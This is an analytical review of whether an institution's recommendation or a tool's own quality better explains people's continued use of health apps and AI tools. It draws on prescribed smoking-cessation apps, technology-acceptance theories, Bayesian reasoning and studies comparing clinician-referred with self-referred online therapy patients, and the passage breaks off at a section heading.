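# Institutional Endorsement, Tool Quality and the Sustained Use of AI Tools

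## What it means for endorsement to matter more than quality

Institutions often tell people which software to use. Doctors prescribe health apps, employers give their staff an AI assistant, and schools approve one chatbot and forbid another. Many people also find such tools on their own. Some keep using a tool for months and others drop it within days, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the recommendation and how much from the tool itself. Much of the evidence concerns health apps, which doctors in some countries have prescribed for several years.

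In Germany a doctor can prescribe Smoke Free, an app that helps people stop smoking. The patient sends the prescription to a health insurer and receives an activation code for 90 days of free use, including a diary, a community chat and a chatbot called the Quit Coach, according to DAP Networks' *DiGA zur Tabakentwöhnung* (2025), an information sheet for pharmacies. A smoker who instead finds the app in the App Store can use the basic version free but needs a paid subscription for the daily plan and the AI Quit Coach, according to the store's *Smoke Free* listing.

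Suppose the first smoker still opens the app after a month and the second does not. The difference may be due to the doctor's recommendation, the money, or the Quit Coach, which the second smoker never had. Someone who raises smoking with a doctor may also have been more serious about quitting already, and might have kept using any adequate app.

A prescription that removes the price of a stop-smoking app would probably raise its use even if the doctor's opinion had no influence on patients. psychenet (2024), a German mental-health information service, lists the rival app NichtraucherHelden at €211 for 12 weeks for people who pay for it themselves, while the insurer pays for those with a prescription. In *Understanding acceptance of digital smoking cessation interventions*, Theile, Schaal and colleagues (2025) surveyed 173 current and former smokers in Germany, and only 29% of those who answered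 the question were willing to pay for a stop-smoking app.

### The endorsement and its package

An endorsement is a statement by an institution or professional that a person should use, or may safely use, a particular tool. The endorsement package is the endorsement plus what usually comes with it: access, payment, permission, training, supervision or obligation.

Institutional endorsement can bring permission, attention from staff or an obligation to use the tool, and each affects use differently. An employee who was afraid to paste a client's letter into a chatbot may start doing so once the legal department approves one, without thinking any better of the chatbot than before. A nurse who looks at a patient's entries every week gives the patient a reason to make them. People who are required to use a tool may keep using it even if they consider it useless.

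To isolate the effect of the endorsement, an experimenter would have to give both smokers free access to the full version of Smoke Free, with the same instructions and follow-up, and have a doctor recommend it to only one of them. Comparing an ordinary prescription with an ordinary download measures the combined effect of the recommendation, free access, instructions and follow-up. A health service deciding whether to pay for prescriptions may want that comparison, but it is weak evidence about the doctor's own influence.

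Intrinsic quality is how accurate, beneficial and easy to use a tool is, whoever recommended it. The NichtraucherHelden app has direct evidence of benefit. *Digital Smoking Cessation With a Comprehensive Guideline-Based App* (Rupp, Rietzler et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 661 smokers got about three minutes of a doctor's advice to stop, and a random half also got the app. Six months later, 20% of the app group and 10% of the others reported a week without tobacco. Both groups got the doctor's advice, so the advice alone cannot explain the gap. However, participants knew which group they were in, and the app's maker is listed among the authors' affiliations. A benefit of this kind does not guarantee continued use, since the app group opened the app less often as the trial went on.

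Quality and endorsement tend to go together. Before German doctors can prescribe an app, its maker must supply evidence that it benefits patients or improves their care, according to the German health ministry's *Digital health applications (DiGA)* (2024). A prescribed app is therefore likely to be better than the first result in an app store search, and a simple comparison of the two would attribute some of the effect of quality to the doctor's endorsement. Survey questions can also mix quality with endorsement. In the sample of Theile and colleagues, people who attached great importance to a doctor's prescription and to scientific evidence had almost four times the odds of accepting a stop-smoking app, compared with people who attached little. The researchers had combined prescription and evidence into one score, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

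### Who chooses the tool

Self-selection bias arises when people who choose a tool themselves already differ from those whom someone else sends to it. A trial of Smoke Free suggests how large such differences can be. Jackson, Kale and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of the Offer of the Smoke Free Smartphone App*, offered the full app free to a random half of 3,143 smokers who wanted to quit. Seven months later, 6.8% of the people with the offer and 7.0% of those without it reported six months of not smoking. But only 395 people, about a quarter of those with the offer, had taken it up, and 12.7% of them reported six months of not smoking.

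Jackson and colleagues concluded that the app helped the smokers who downloaded it, and the difference remained after they adjusted for the main characteristics recorded at the start. The results for the rest of the group make this hard to accept in full. Without the 395 who took the app, about 57 of the remaining 1,169 people quit, or 4.9%, compared with 7.0% of people who were never offered it. This pattern would be expected if the more determined smokers took the app and many of them would have quit anyway. Missing answers may also have widened the gap, because the researchers counted everyone who did not reply as a smoker, and people who take up an app are probably more likely to answer questionnaires.

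A comparison of prescribed and self-chosen apps could be biased in either direction. People who search for an app themselves may be keener, while people with a prescription may be sicker and have more reason to persist. People with a prescription may also be older. The app users whom Theile and colleagues found, mainly through social media, were 37 on average, while German insurers put the average for users of prescribed apps at 47.

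### Uptake, adherence and sustained use

Uptake means using the tool at least once, for example by activating a prescribed app. Sustained use means still using it after a stated period, such as 30 days or six months, whether or not anyone set an intended amount. Adherence, a term from medicine, is use measured against an intended amount, such as a set of prescribed modules, and can't be calculated without one. A patient who takes one tablet a day is fully adherent if the doctor recommended one and half adherent if the doctor recommended two.

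Many studies of digital health don't state how much use was recommended. Sieverink, Kelders and van Gemert-Pijnen (2017), in *Clarifying the Concept of Adherence to eHealth Technology*, argue that to measure adherence, researchers need a record of what each person did, a stated intended amount and a reason for choosing that amount. Of the 62 studies of adherence they reviewed, 34 had no intended amount and treated more use as better. Another 23 set a threshold without justifying it. The remaining five gave a justification. In one of these, the researchers asked for 66% of the program because earlier studies had suggested this was a therapeutic dose. Patoz, Hidalgo-Mazzei and colleagues (2021), in *Patients' adherence to smartphone apps in the management of bipolar disorder*, found no adherence data in 39 of the 118 articles they read in full.

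NichtraucherHelden shows why the threshold is hard to set. psychenet describes the intended use as one module a day for three months, while Rupp and colleagues describe a core program of nine units followed by 76 days of voluntary follow-up. A smoker who finishes the nine units, quits smoking and deletes the app has adhered completely by Rupp and colleagues' description but hardly at all by psychenet's. Deleting the app doesn't have to mean failure either, since people also leave a program because they have recovered or reached their goal, as Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*.

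Even with an agreed threshold, measured adherence depends on the choice of statistic. In *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression*, Forbes, Keleher and colleagues (2023) found that 44.2% of participants in trials of digital programs for depression completed every module, while the average participant completed 60.7% of the modules. Both figures are based on the assumption that the whole program is the intended amount, which Sieverink and colleagues question because some people need less of it than others.

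Of the stages of use, researchers report the end least often. Grayek, Krishnamurti and colleagues (2023), in *Collection and Analysis of Adherence Information for Software as a Medical Device*, looked at 20 articles on American medical apps with a prescribed pattern of use. Sixteen described how people used the app between starting and stopping, but only four described when they stopped. Reporting on chatbots is inconsistent too. According to *Conversational Agents Supporting Self-Management in People With a Chronic Disease* (2025), one research team used "adherence" to mean the share of a chatbot's conversations that users answered, while another used "engagement" for a very similar measure.

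Patients who are prescribed an app have usually been told how much to use it, while people who download it from a store have not agreed to any amount, whatever the developer intended. Sustained use applies to both groups, so it is the fairer measure for comparing prescribed with self-chosen tools, though it cannot distinguish people who stopped satisfied from those who stopped disappointed.

### Trust and reliance

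Sustained use also differs from trust and reliance. Trust is a person's belief that a tool will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, so they have to measure it by behavior. A radiologist is a sustained user with very little reliance if she opens an AI scan reader for every patient because the hospital requires it, but overrules it whenever it disagrees with her.

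Whether her caution is sensible depends on how accurate the software is. Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a tool and how accurate it is. People over-rely on a tool when they accept wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. An endorsement that raises trust in a tool without changing its accuracy could help users who were too wary and harm those who already trusted it too much.

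### A two-by-two design

A hypothetical experimenter randomly assigns people a good or a weak tool for the same job, and gives a random half of each group an institution's recommendation to use it. Everyone has the same access, price and support. *Understanding Adherence to Digital Health Technologies* (Figueiredo, Alcântara and colleagues, 2025) sorts the influences on adherence into personal factors, the technology, social and professional support, and the wider context. Random assignment balances the personal factors on average, and the experimenter can hold most of the others constant. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group still using the tool after 30 days.

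| | Good tool | Weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | a = 50% | b = 30% |
| Not endorsed | c = 40% | d = 15% |

The endorsement effect is the gain from a recommendation, averaged over the two tools:

E = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)] = ½(10 + 15) = 12.5 percentage points.

The quality effect is the gain from having the good tool, averaged over the endorsed and unendorsed groups:

Q = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)] = ½(20 + 25) = 22.5 percentage points.

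Subtracting one from the other removes a and d, because a counts in favor of both effects and d counts against both:

E − Q = b − c = 30 − 40 = −10 percentage points.

Endorsement matters more than quality exactly when more people keep using the weak tool with a recommendation than the good tool without one. Here, fewer do. Using odds instead of percentage points would change the size of the gap but not which is higher, since b is below c on either scale. The average effect of a recommendation, 12.5 points, hides a difference between the tools, because the recommendation adds 15 points for the weak tool and 10 for the good one.

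Everyday comparisons usually involve the groups that cancel out, a and d. The difference between a prescribed app with good evidence and a mediocre app from a store is a − d, the sum of the two effects, which is 35 points in this example. It would also be 35 points if endorsement contributed 22.5 and quality 12.5. Separating the two effects requires the mixed groups, and endorsed weak tools are hard to find when the endorser demands evidence first.

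The measured effect of a recommendation also depends on who is counted. Suppose 100 people receive a recommendation for an app, 80 activate it and 40 still use it a month later. Of another 100 who only see the app in a store, 20 activate it and 12 still use it a month later. Among all 100 people in each group, the recommendation raises sustained use from 12% to 40%. Among only those who activated the app, it appears to lower sustained use from 60% to 50%, because it brought in people who were less interested to begin with.

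Real figures can be far below those in the table. Forbes and colleagues cite a study of 93 Android mental-health apps in which 3.3% of users were still active on day 30. Use tends to be higher in trials. In a review that Smith and colleagues cite, use of unguided mental-health programs was about four times as high in research studies as in later everyday use, perhaps because the studies involved extra human contact and assessments. If c and d were both near 3%, quality could make little measurable difference between the unendorsed groups, and endorsement would have the larger effect as soon as it raised continued use of the weak tool by a few percentage points.

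The result also depends on which endorsement and which tools the experimenter picks. If the weak tool were replaced with one nearly as good, b might be 46% and d 35%. Endorsement would then add 10.5 points and quality only 4.5, although the recommendation would be no more persuasive than before. The type of recommendation matters too. With the original tools, a line in a staff newsletter might raise use of the weak tool from 15% to 18%, far below the good tool's 40%, while personal advice from a trusted doctor might raise it to 45%. A doctor's advice and a tool's accuracy or ease of use have no common unit, so no single ranking of endorsement and quality can hold for every tool and every institution.

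## Theories of why a recommendation changes use, and why the effect may fade

A patient may open a prescribed app because she takes the prescription as a sign that the app works, or because she knows the doctor will ask about it at the next visit. Her own experience of the app can soon replace her reliance on the doctor's opinion, but if she expects to be asked about it, she may keep opening it for as long as the appointments continue, whatever she thinks of it. Researchers have built theories of technology use around both reasons, and these lead to different predictions about how long a recommendation will affect use.

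### Usefulness and social pressure at work

Much of the research on why employees accept new software starts from the technology acceptance model, which explains use by two beliefs: that a system would improve one's job performance (perceived usefulness) and that using it would take little effort (perceived ease of use). Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested questionnaires for both beliefs in two studies, with 152 users and four programs in total. In one study, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and ease of use at 0.45. In the other, people predicted their own future use, and the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59. Both studies relied on people's own reports or predictions of use, so a wish to give consistent answers may explain part of the correlations.

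A theory based on these two beliefs does not treat other people's opinions as a separate influence. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) tested whether such opinions matter by following 107 students for 14 weeks after a one-hour introduction to a word processor. They measured subjective norm, a person's belief that people important to them think they should do something, and found that it had no effect on the students' intentions to use the program. By the end of the study, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions, and the small effect of ease of use had weakened.

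*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared voluntary with mandatory use among 215 employees whose organizations were introducing new software. Staff at an entertainment company could choose whether to use a meeting program, and staff at a telecommunications company could choose whether to use a product database. Bank analysts had to use a program for evaluating accounts, and accountants in public administration had to use a new bookkeeping system. The employees answered questionnaires after training, then one month and three months after the software arrived.

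The table gives results for an extended version of the technology acceptance model. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a belief had intentions 0.20 standard deviations stronger, if the other beliefs in the model were equal.

| Setting and belief | After training | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary: usefulness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
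| Voluntary: subjective norm | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mandatory: usefulness | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mandatory: subjective norm | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Other people's opinions mattered only in the mandatory settings, and only early on. In five other models that Venkatesh and colleagues fitted to the same mandatory data, the coefficients for social influence were still between 0.21 and 0.27 after one month but no higher than 0.05 after three. They argue that people comply when others can reward or punish them, and that new users, who have little other information, rely on others' opinions until they know what the software does for their work and can decide on that basis. The mandatory settings included only 96 people, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

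Recommendations may have affected use in the voluntary settings despite the near-zero coefficients there. An employee may think a database is probably good because her manager rates it highly. Her manager's opinion then raises perceived usefulness, and in a statistical model that includes both subjective norm and perceived usefulness, the coefficient for usefulness captures the whole effect. If a recommendation raised perceived usefulness by half a standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.60 for usefulness would imply a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in intention, even if the coefficient for subjective norm were zero. Venkatesh and Davis (2000) provide some evidence for this route. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* followed 156 people at four organizations and used social influence, together with features such as output quality, to explain perceived usefulness.

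Venkatesh and colleagues also didn't vary the recommendation. Everyone in a mandatory setting had the same instruction, so its effect can't appear in the coefficients, which compare employees who felt more pressure with those who felt less.

Venkatesh and colleagues used these results to build a combined model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. It has four causes of use: expected gains in performance, expected effort, social influence, and "facilitating conditions" such as having the resources, knowledge and help to use a system. Their questions about social influence also covered whether senior management had been helpful and whether the organization had supported the system, so they measured some of the help and support that come with an endorsement as well as the endorsement itself.

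In the combined model, the effect of social influence may fade more slowly for some people. It was strongest among older women in mandatory settings, where its coefficient fell only from 0.25 after training to 0.20 at three months. In two further organizations, the coefficient for this group fell from 0.27 to 0.16. By contrast, facilitating conditions (employees' sense that they had the means to use the software) did not predict logged use at first in the original four organizations, but did predict it between the third and sixth months. Access and support may therefore keep people using a tool after the recommendation has lost its influence.

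### When experience meets expectation

People deciding whether to keep using a service have experience with it that first-time users lack. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, used this difference to build a separate theory of continued use and tested it in a survey of online banking customers. In this theory, people compare their experience of the service with what they expected. If it matches or exceeds their expectations, they become more satisfied and think it more useful, and both make them more willing to continue. The survey measured the intention to continue, which is weaker evidence than a record of continued use.

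In Bhattacherjee's model, a recommendation could raise first use but lower later use. Suppose an app deserves 6 out of 10. A person who found it in a store and expected a 5 is pleasantly surprised, while a patient who expected an 8 after a doctor's praise led them to try it is disappointed. A more modest recommendation might attract fewer people but keep a larger share of them.

Expectations can also protect a tool. According to *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a Newcastle University reference page that draws on work by Lankton and McKnight, people may judge a complex technology more by what they expected than by how it performed, because its performance is hard to evaluate. The patient in the example might then give the app a 7. Bad experiences also affect satisfaction more than good ones. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* reports a field study of 1,113 people at two points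 in time, which supported a model combining both ideas. In such a model, people overlook a small gap between expectation and experience and exaggerate a large one. A doctor's praise could still help a slightly disappointing app but make a very poor one seem even worse.

Vedadi and Warkentin (2016), who re-examined the theory for mobile banking, note that the evidence for it included an industry study of why customers had given up a service. The main reasons were slow access, busy lines, poor help lines and other technical problems. Customers notice failures like these at once, which makes their disappointment easy to explain, whereas bad advice can take much longer to notice.

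### Someone who will ask

A prescription can put a patient in regular contact with someone who follows his progress. In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) propose that such contact keeps people using online health programs because it creates accountability, the expectation that someone may ask them to justify what they did or failed to do. The supporting person, whom they call a coach, may be a clinician, a student or a layperson. Automatic reminders also help, but less than a person does.

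The patient and the coach should agree in advance on what the patient will do. A patient who learns only afterward that he has to explain a missed week is likely to defend himself instead of thinking about what went wrong. The coach should ask about things the patient controls, such as completed exercises, because holding people to an outcome such as a depression score tends to reduce adherence and cause distress. The patient also has to see the coach as legitimate, which means expert, trustworthy, well-meaning, and offering something in return for the effort.

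An institution's good reputation can help establish that legitimacy. Mohr and colleagues suggest that a website from a known university, rather than an unknown company, can make a coach more credible before the first contact. But the coach then has to keep the patient's confidence, for instance by calling at the agreed times. A famous hospital's logo on an app should therefore raise first use but do little for later use if nobody follows up with patients. Regular calls from a nurse, even one from an unknown clinic, could keep people using the app for as long as the calls continue.

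Supervision can also reduce use. Patients may resist monitoring that feels like control, and a patient who already uses the program regularly may take further calls as a sign that the coach doubts him. Mohr and colleagues based their model mostly on organizational psychology, motivation research and laboratory studies of communication, and nobody had tested its parts in clinical programs when they published it. A later review by Tremain, McEnery and colleagues (2020), *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses*, found that human support is usually associated with better adherence, though some direct comparisons found no difference.

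### Choosing for oneself

The warning about control comes from self-determination theory, which Mohr and colleagues include in their model. Motivation is intrinsic when people do something out of interest, curiosity or enjoyment, and extrinsic when the reason comes from outside, with degrees in between. An employee may use an AI assistant because company rules require it, because she would feel guilty about ignoring her manager's advice, or because she wants to write better reports and thinks it helps. The last reason is the most likely to keep her using it after a change of manager.

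Behavior that depends on an outside motivator tends to fade once the motivator is gone, so people who choose a tool themselves may keep using it longer than people who are referred to it. This effect would come from the act of choosing and would be separate from self-selection bias. To isolate it, an experimenter could let a randomly selected half of a group of volunteers choose between two apps, then assign the apps to the other half in the same proportions. If the people who chose their app used it longer, prior enthusiasm could not explain the difference.

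Endorsement doesn't have to weaken a person's own motivation. A doctor who explains why an app might help, and lets the patient refuse it, can lead the patient to adopt the goal as his own. In the research that Mohr and colleagues review, praise strengthened adults' intrinsic motivation unless it felt controlling, while money and other tangible rewards could weaken people's existing interest in a task. Thanking staff for using an AI tool well may therefore work better than paying them a bonus for logging in.

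Free choice does not guarantee continued use either. Mohr and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which only about one in eight or nine people clearly benefited from programs they worked through alone. They conclude that most patients need some outside push at first, and that the coach should help them replace it with reasons of their own.

### How experience should correct a recommendation

A person can use Bayes' rule to calculate how quickly experience should replace a recommendation. They start with the odds that the tool is useful, where odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%. When new evidence arrives, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the tool is useful divided by its probability if the tool is useless.

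Imagine two people who try a tool that is in fact useless. Both assume that a useful tool fails half the time and a useless one fails every time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.5/1, so each failure halves the odds. The user without an endorsement starts at 1 to 1. The user with one starts at 3 to 1, which is reasonable if the institution is three times as likely to recommend a useful tool as a useless one. After n failures their beliefs are:

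Without endorsement: odds = 1/2ⁿ, probability = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

With endorsement: odds = 3/2ⁿ, probability = 3/(3 + 2ⁿ)

| Failures seen | Without endorsement | With endorsement | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 60% | 26.7 |
| 2 | 20% | 42.9% | 22.9 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 27.3% | 16.2 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 15.8% | 9.9 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 8.6% | 5.5 |

The gap grows slightly at first, because a failure moves a person at 50% further than one at 75%. It then shrinks quickly, because both users' chances become small, even though the endorsed user's odds remain three times as high throughout.

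In this example, the endorsement's effect fades with the number of failures a person sees, so time matters only because it gives people more chances to use the tool. Someone who tries a writing assistant every day could see five failures within a week, while someone who opens a tax assistant once a year would need five years to see as many.

An endorsement can nevertheless have a permanent effect on use. Suppose a useful tool fails half the time, a useless tool always fails, and people quit once they think the tool is less than 25% likely to be useful. Suppose they reach that point after two straight failures without an endorsement and after four with one. If the tool is useless, the endorsement only delays quitting. A useful tool has a 1 in 4 chance of failing both of its first two tries, but only a 1 in 16 chance of failing all of its first four. A single success shows that the tool is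 useful, so 75% of users would keep it for good without an endorsement, compared with about 94% with one. The rest would quit after early bad luck and never gather the evidence that would change their minds.

### Failures that users cannot see

The calculation depends on people noticing failures. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs rarely learns how the other choice would have turned out. Someone whose mood improves during app-based therapy can't tell whether it would have improved anyway. Some smokers in the NichtraucherHelden trial quit without the app, so those who quit with it couldn't know whether they had needed it.

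If the results of a useless tool look exactly like those of a useful one, the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 1 and 3 to 1, and the gap is still 25 points after a hundred uses, so continued use never corrects a mistaken endorsement.

Correction can be very slow even when people notice some failures. If they notice one failure in ten, they see a failure in 10% of uses of a useless tool and 5% of uses of a useful one. A noticed failure still halves the odds that the tool is useful, but each use without a noticed failure multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, because such uses are slightly more common with a useful tool. After 50 uses and five noticed failures, the endorsed user believes the tool is 52% likely to be useful and the other user 26%. They are still 25 points apart, although they have noticed as many failures as the users in the last row of the table. These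 imaginary users reason perfectly, but real users who count every uneventful use as a success would become more confident in the useless tool over time.

This limits how far the workplace studies apply to AI tools. An accountant soon finds out when a bookkeeping system loses an entry, but an employee using an AI assistant may miss a wrong figure in a well-written summary. She will notice a slow answer or a broken table, so she would quickly learn whether the assistant is convenient, but she would learn only slowly, or never, whether it is accurate. The three-month fade that Venkatesh and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how long an employer's assurance of accuracy will influence her.

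### Predictions that separate the theories

If a recommendation works by informing people, its effect should fade faster for tools with obvious failures, such as a transcription program, than for tools with less obvious ones, such as a therapy chatbot. If it works by social pressure, the effect's duration should depend on how long the pressure lasts, and it should matter little how obvious the failures are.

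Varying the strength of the praise would help distinguish the Bayesian account from Bhattacherjee's. In the Bayesian example, a user who starts with more confidence always ends with more confidence after the same experience. In Bhattacherjee's account, strong praise could leave people less willing to continue than faint praise or none, if overpraised tools disappoint them. The comparison would have to include everyone who received the recommendation, because strong praise also leads less interested people to try the tool.

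An experimenter could separate the effect of a respected name from that of continuing supervision by sending some patients a letter from a famous hospital and arranging weekly calls from an unknown nurse for others. Mohr and colleagues' model predicts that the calls will sustain use better than the letter, and that use will drop after the calls stop, but least among patients with strong motivation of their own. If the letter still raised use six months later with nobody checking, a lasting belief in the app or a habit formed in the first weeks would explain that better than the model does.

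The theories also differ on what happens when an employer stops requiring staff to use a tool. If perceived usefulness has already replaced social pressure as the reason for use, as Venkatesh and colleagues suggest, employees who find the tool useful should keep using it about as much as before. Self-determination theory predicts that use will fall, especially among employees who never accepted the reason for the requirement. A study that ends while the requirement is still in force can't show which prediction is right, because everyone still has to use the tool.

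## Observational comparisons of prescribed and self-chosen health programs

Several research teams have compared people whose clinician referred them to a digital health program with people who came to one on their own. The teams did not assign people at random, so the groups often differed in age, schooling and the amount of help they got. Most of the programs are a series of online lessons in cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In some comparisons, people referred by a clinician finished more of the program. In others, mostly where both groups had the same help from a therapist, people who came on their own did as well or better.

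### Higher completion with a clinician's backing

*The effectiveness of internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for health anxiety* (Newby, Haskelberg and colleagues, 2020) followed 391 people who took a six-lesson online course for health anxiety, an excessive fear of serious illness. A family doctor, psychologist or other clinician supervised 79 of them, and the other 312 worked alone. Adherence to the course was 45.6% in the supervised group and 33.0% among those working alone.

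The gap is 12.6 percentage points, but 79 people is a small group. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.456 × 0.544/79 + 0.330 × 0.670/312) = 0.062, or 6.2 points,

so the 95% confidence interval is 12.6 ± 1.96 × 6.2, which runs from about 0 to 25 points. The true difference could be negligible or very large.

Even if the gap is real, the clinician's opinion of the course may not have contributed to it. Referral came with supervision, so only the referred users had someone following their progress. The comparison measures the combined effect of endorsement and supervision, and clinicians may also have referred patients they expected to finish.

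*The effectiveness of internet cognitive behaviour therapy (iCBT) for social anxiety disorder* (Williams, O'Moore and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of supervision among patients who all had a clinician's endorsement. The patients took a six-lesson course from This Way Up, an Australian online clinic. The clinician who prescribed the course also supervised 368 of them. Another 192 were referred to the clinic itself, where a specialist in cognitive behavioral therapy supervised them. All six lessons were completed by 52% of the patients supervised by their prescribing clinician and 59% of those supervised by a specialist, a difference small enough to be chance.

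Early dropout differed more clearly. A quarter of the patients supervised by their prescriber stopped within the first three lessons, compared with 13% of those supervised by a specialist. Both groups had a clinician's endorsement, so endorsement alone can't explain the difference. Better supervision might explain it, but most of the specialists' patients had also seen a senior psychiatrist in person before starting, and that visit may have screened out people who were unlikely to continue.

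Williams and colleagues also found that completion did not depend on the prescriber's profession. If patients kept going out of respect for medical authority, one might expect a medical specialist's patients to finish more often than a psychologist's. But the test was weak because medical specialists were the prescribers for only 65 patients.

### Prescriptions from a familiar doctor, and payment

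*Real-world outcomes for a digital prescription mobile application for adults* (2024) covers 843 people prescribed Mahana IBS, an American app that offers three months of cognitive behavioral therapy for irritable bowel syndrome. Even with a prescription, only 38% reached the fifth of the ten sessions, and 19% finished them all.

Some patients got their prescription from their own health care provider and others through a third-party telehealth visit. The odds of adherence were 1.48 times as high with a prescription from one's own provider (95% interval 1.07 to 2.05). For example, if a third of the telehealth patients adhered (odds of 0.5), about 43% of those with a prescription from their own provider would adhere (odds of 0.74).

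A patient may take a familiar doctor's advice more seriously than a stranger's. But a familiar doctor is also more likely to see the patient again and ask about the app. People who used telehealth may also have found the app online first and needed only a prescription to get it. If so, they were more like people who choose an app themselves, and they may have differed from the other patients before either group opened it.

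Paying for the app also predicted adherence, with an odds ratio of 1.93 (1.41 to 2.63). With the same baseline adherence of one third, that would mean about 49% adherence among people who paid. The two intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show that payment mattered more than the source of the prescription. People who pay may be more serious about treatment from the start, or they may use an app more because they want their money's worth.

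Hilvert-Bruce, Rossouw and colleagues (2012), in *Adherence as a determinant of effectiveness of internet cognitive behavioural therapy*, found that adherence to This Way Up's prescribed courses improved when reminders, a choice of course and timing, and a financial cost were added. A price can raise the completion rate just by deterring people who would have dropped out, so comparing free prescribed apps with paid store apps could understate the effect of the prescription's other features.

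### The Nerva analysis

The largest comparison, of about 22,500 paying users, comes from Mindset Health, which has an interest in the result because it makes the app they used. The app, Nerva, is a six-week hypnotherapy program for irritable bowel syndrome. The company asked new users whether a health care provider had referred them. Of the 1,361 who said yes, 37% completed the final session, compared with 24.4% of the 21,136 who said no. The gap is almost the same as in the health-anxiety course, but the larger sample gives a narrower confidence interval, from about 10 to 15 percentage points.

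Everyone paid and got the same program, so neither free access nor supervision within the program can explain the gap. In this respect the design comes closer than the health-anxiety study to isolating the effect of a recommendation, but the data are much weaker. A user's "yes" could mean anything from a written referral to a passing remark, and the company reported no adjustment for age or severity. The company says only about 30% of people with irritable bowel syndrome consult a physician, so the referred users were probably sicker than the rest. Some referred users may also have paid less, since the company offers patient discounts through its portal for clinicians. A clinician who recommended Nerva may also have asked about it at the next appointment.

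Mindset Health also reports that 17.7% of referred users improved, compared with 11.9% of the others. It counted everyone who skipped the final questionnaire as not improved. Referred users were more likely to finish the program and to answer the questionnaire. Among those who answered, 78% of referred users and 82% of the others reported improvement, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The same therapist for both groups

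At Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, Norway, patients could reach eCoping, an online therapy clinic, through their GP or by emailing the clinic themselves. Bjarke, Gjestad and Nordgreen (2025), in *Effectiveness of General Practitioner Referral Versus Self-Referral Pathways*, compared 305 GP-referred patients with 155 self-referred patients. All had moderate depression, panic disorder or social anxiety disorder, and completed a diagnostic interview in person before they started.

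The treatment was a guided program of up to 14 weeks, in which a therapist monitored each patient's progress and sent feedback. The therapist wrote to each patient at least once a week, spent 10 to 30 minutes a week on them, and texted anyone who had been silent for a week. Therapists followed the same protocol however the patient had entered the program.

The self-referred patients improved more. The effect size, which is the average fall in symptoms divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 0.97 for GP-referred patients at the end of treatment and 1.22 six months later. For self-referred patients it was 1.34 and 1.58. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the two groups started at similar levels, 46 and 44, and the self-referred patients' scores fell by about six points more. Most of the difference came from depression and panic disorder. The difference in social anxiety disorder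 was small and could be due to chance.

Improvement does not show how much patients used the program, and the clinic's software could not export records of their activity. The nearest substitute is the number of questionnaires a patient did not complete, because a new one became available at the end of each module. The table gives the average number missing.

| Diagnosis | GP-referred | Self-referred | P value |
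|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.62 |
| Panic disorder | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.051 |
| Social anxiety disorder | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.14 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant, but all three favor the self-referred patients, and each diagnosis group had fewer than 200 people. The precision-weighted average difference is about 0.8 fewer missing questionnaires for self-referred patients (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 1.4). This is a rough calculation from published averages, and people can skip a questionnaire and still do the exercises. The comparison shows no sign that GP referral made patients use the program more.

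Staples, Webb and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Self-Referral and Referral via Primary Care Providers*, found a similar result in Western Australia. Two online clinics there offered the same free course of five lessons over eight weeks. One, PORTS, served people facing disadvantage and accepted only patients referred by a GP or another approved practitioner. At the other, MindSpot, 98% of patients referred themselves. Distress scores, on a scale from 10 to 50, fell from 30.6 to 22.2 among 780 PORTS patients and from 29.8 to 20.8 among 425 MindSpot patients. Three months later, the MindSpot score had fallen slightly further, to 19.5, while the PORTS score was almost unchanged at 22.0.

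The PORTS patients were older, less educated and less often employed, so their slightly smaller improvement is weak evidence against referral. Staples and colleagues emphasize that patients at both clinics did well.

*Patient referral from primary care to psychological therapy services*, by Jonker, Thwaites and Fisher, examined a year of medical records from seven English general practices. GPs referred some patients and told others to contact the therapy service themselves, while a third group contacted it without prompting. According to Bjarke and colleagues, attendance at later therapy sessions did not differ significantly between the three groups.

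The middle group is useful because these patients had their doctor's advice but had to contact the service themselves. If the advice had a strong lasting effect, they should have attended more than the unprompted patients. But the service offered psychological therapy generally, not one digital program, and a therapist expecting a patient at a set time may influence attendance far more than a GP who suggested therapy a month earlier.

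An earlier evaluation, *Improving access to psychological therapy*, found no significant difference in improvement between self-referred and GP-referred patients in Newham, London. Results elsewhere vary. *Predicting the path to guided ICBT success across referral pathway* (Bjarke, Gjestad and Nordgreen, 2026) cites one study in which GP-referred patients did better, others in which self-referred patients did better, and one that found no difference. It also cites a meta-analysis in which studies that recruited openly, for instance through web advertisements, found larger effects for depression but not for anxiety. Self-referral therefore doesn't reliably produce better results, even if it did in Bergen.

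### Who referred themselves in Bergen

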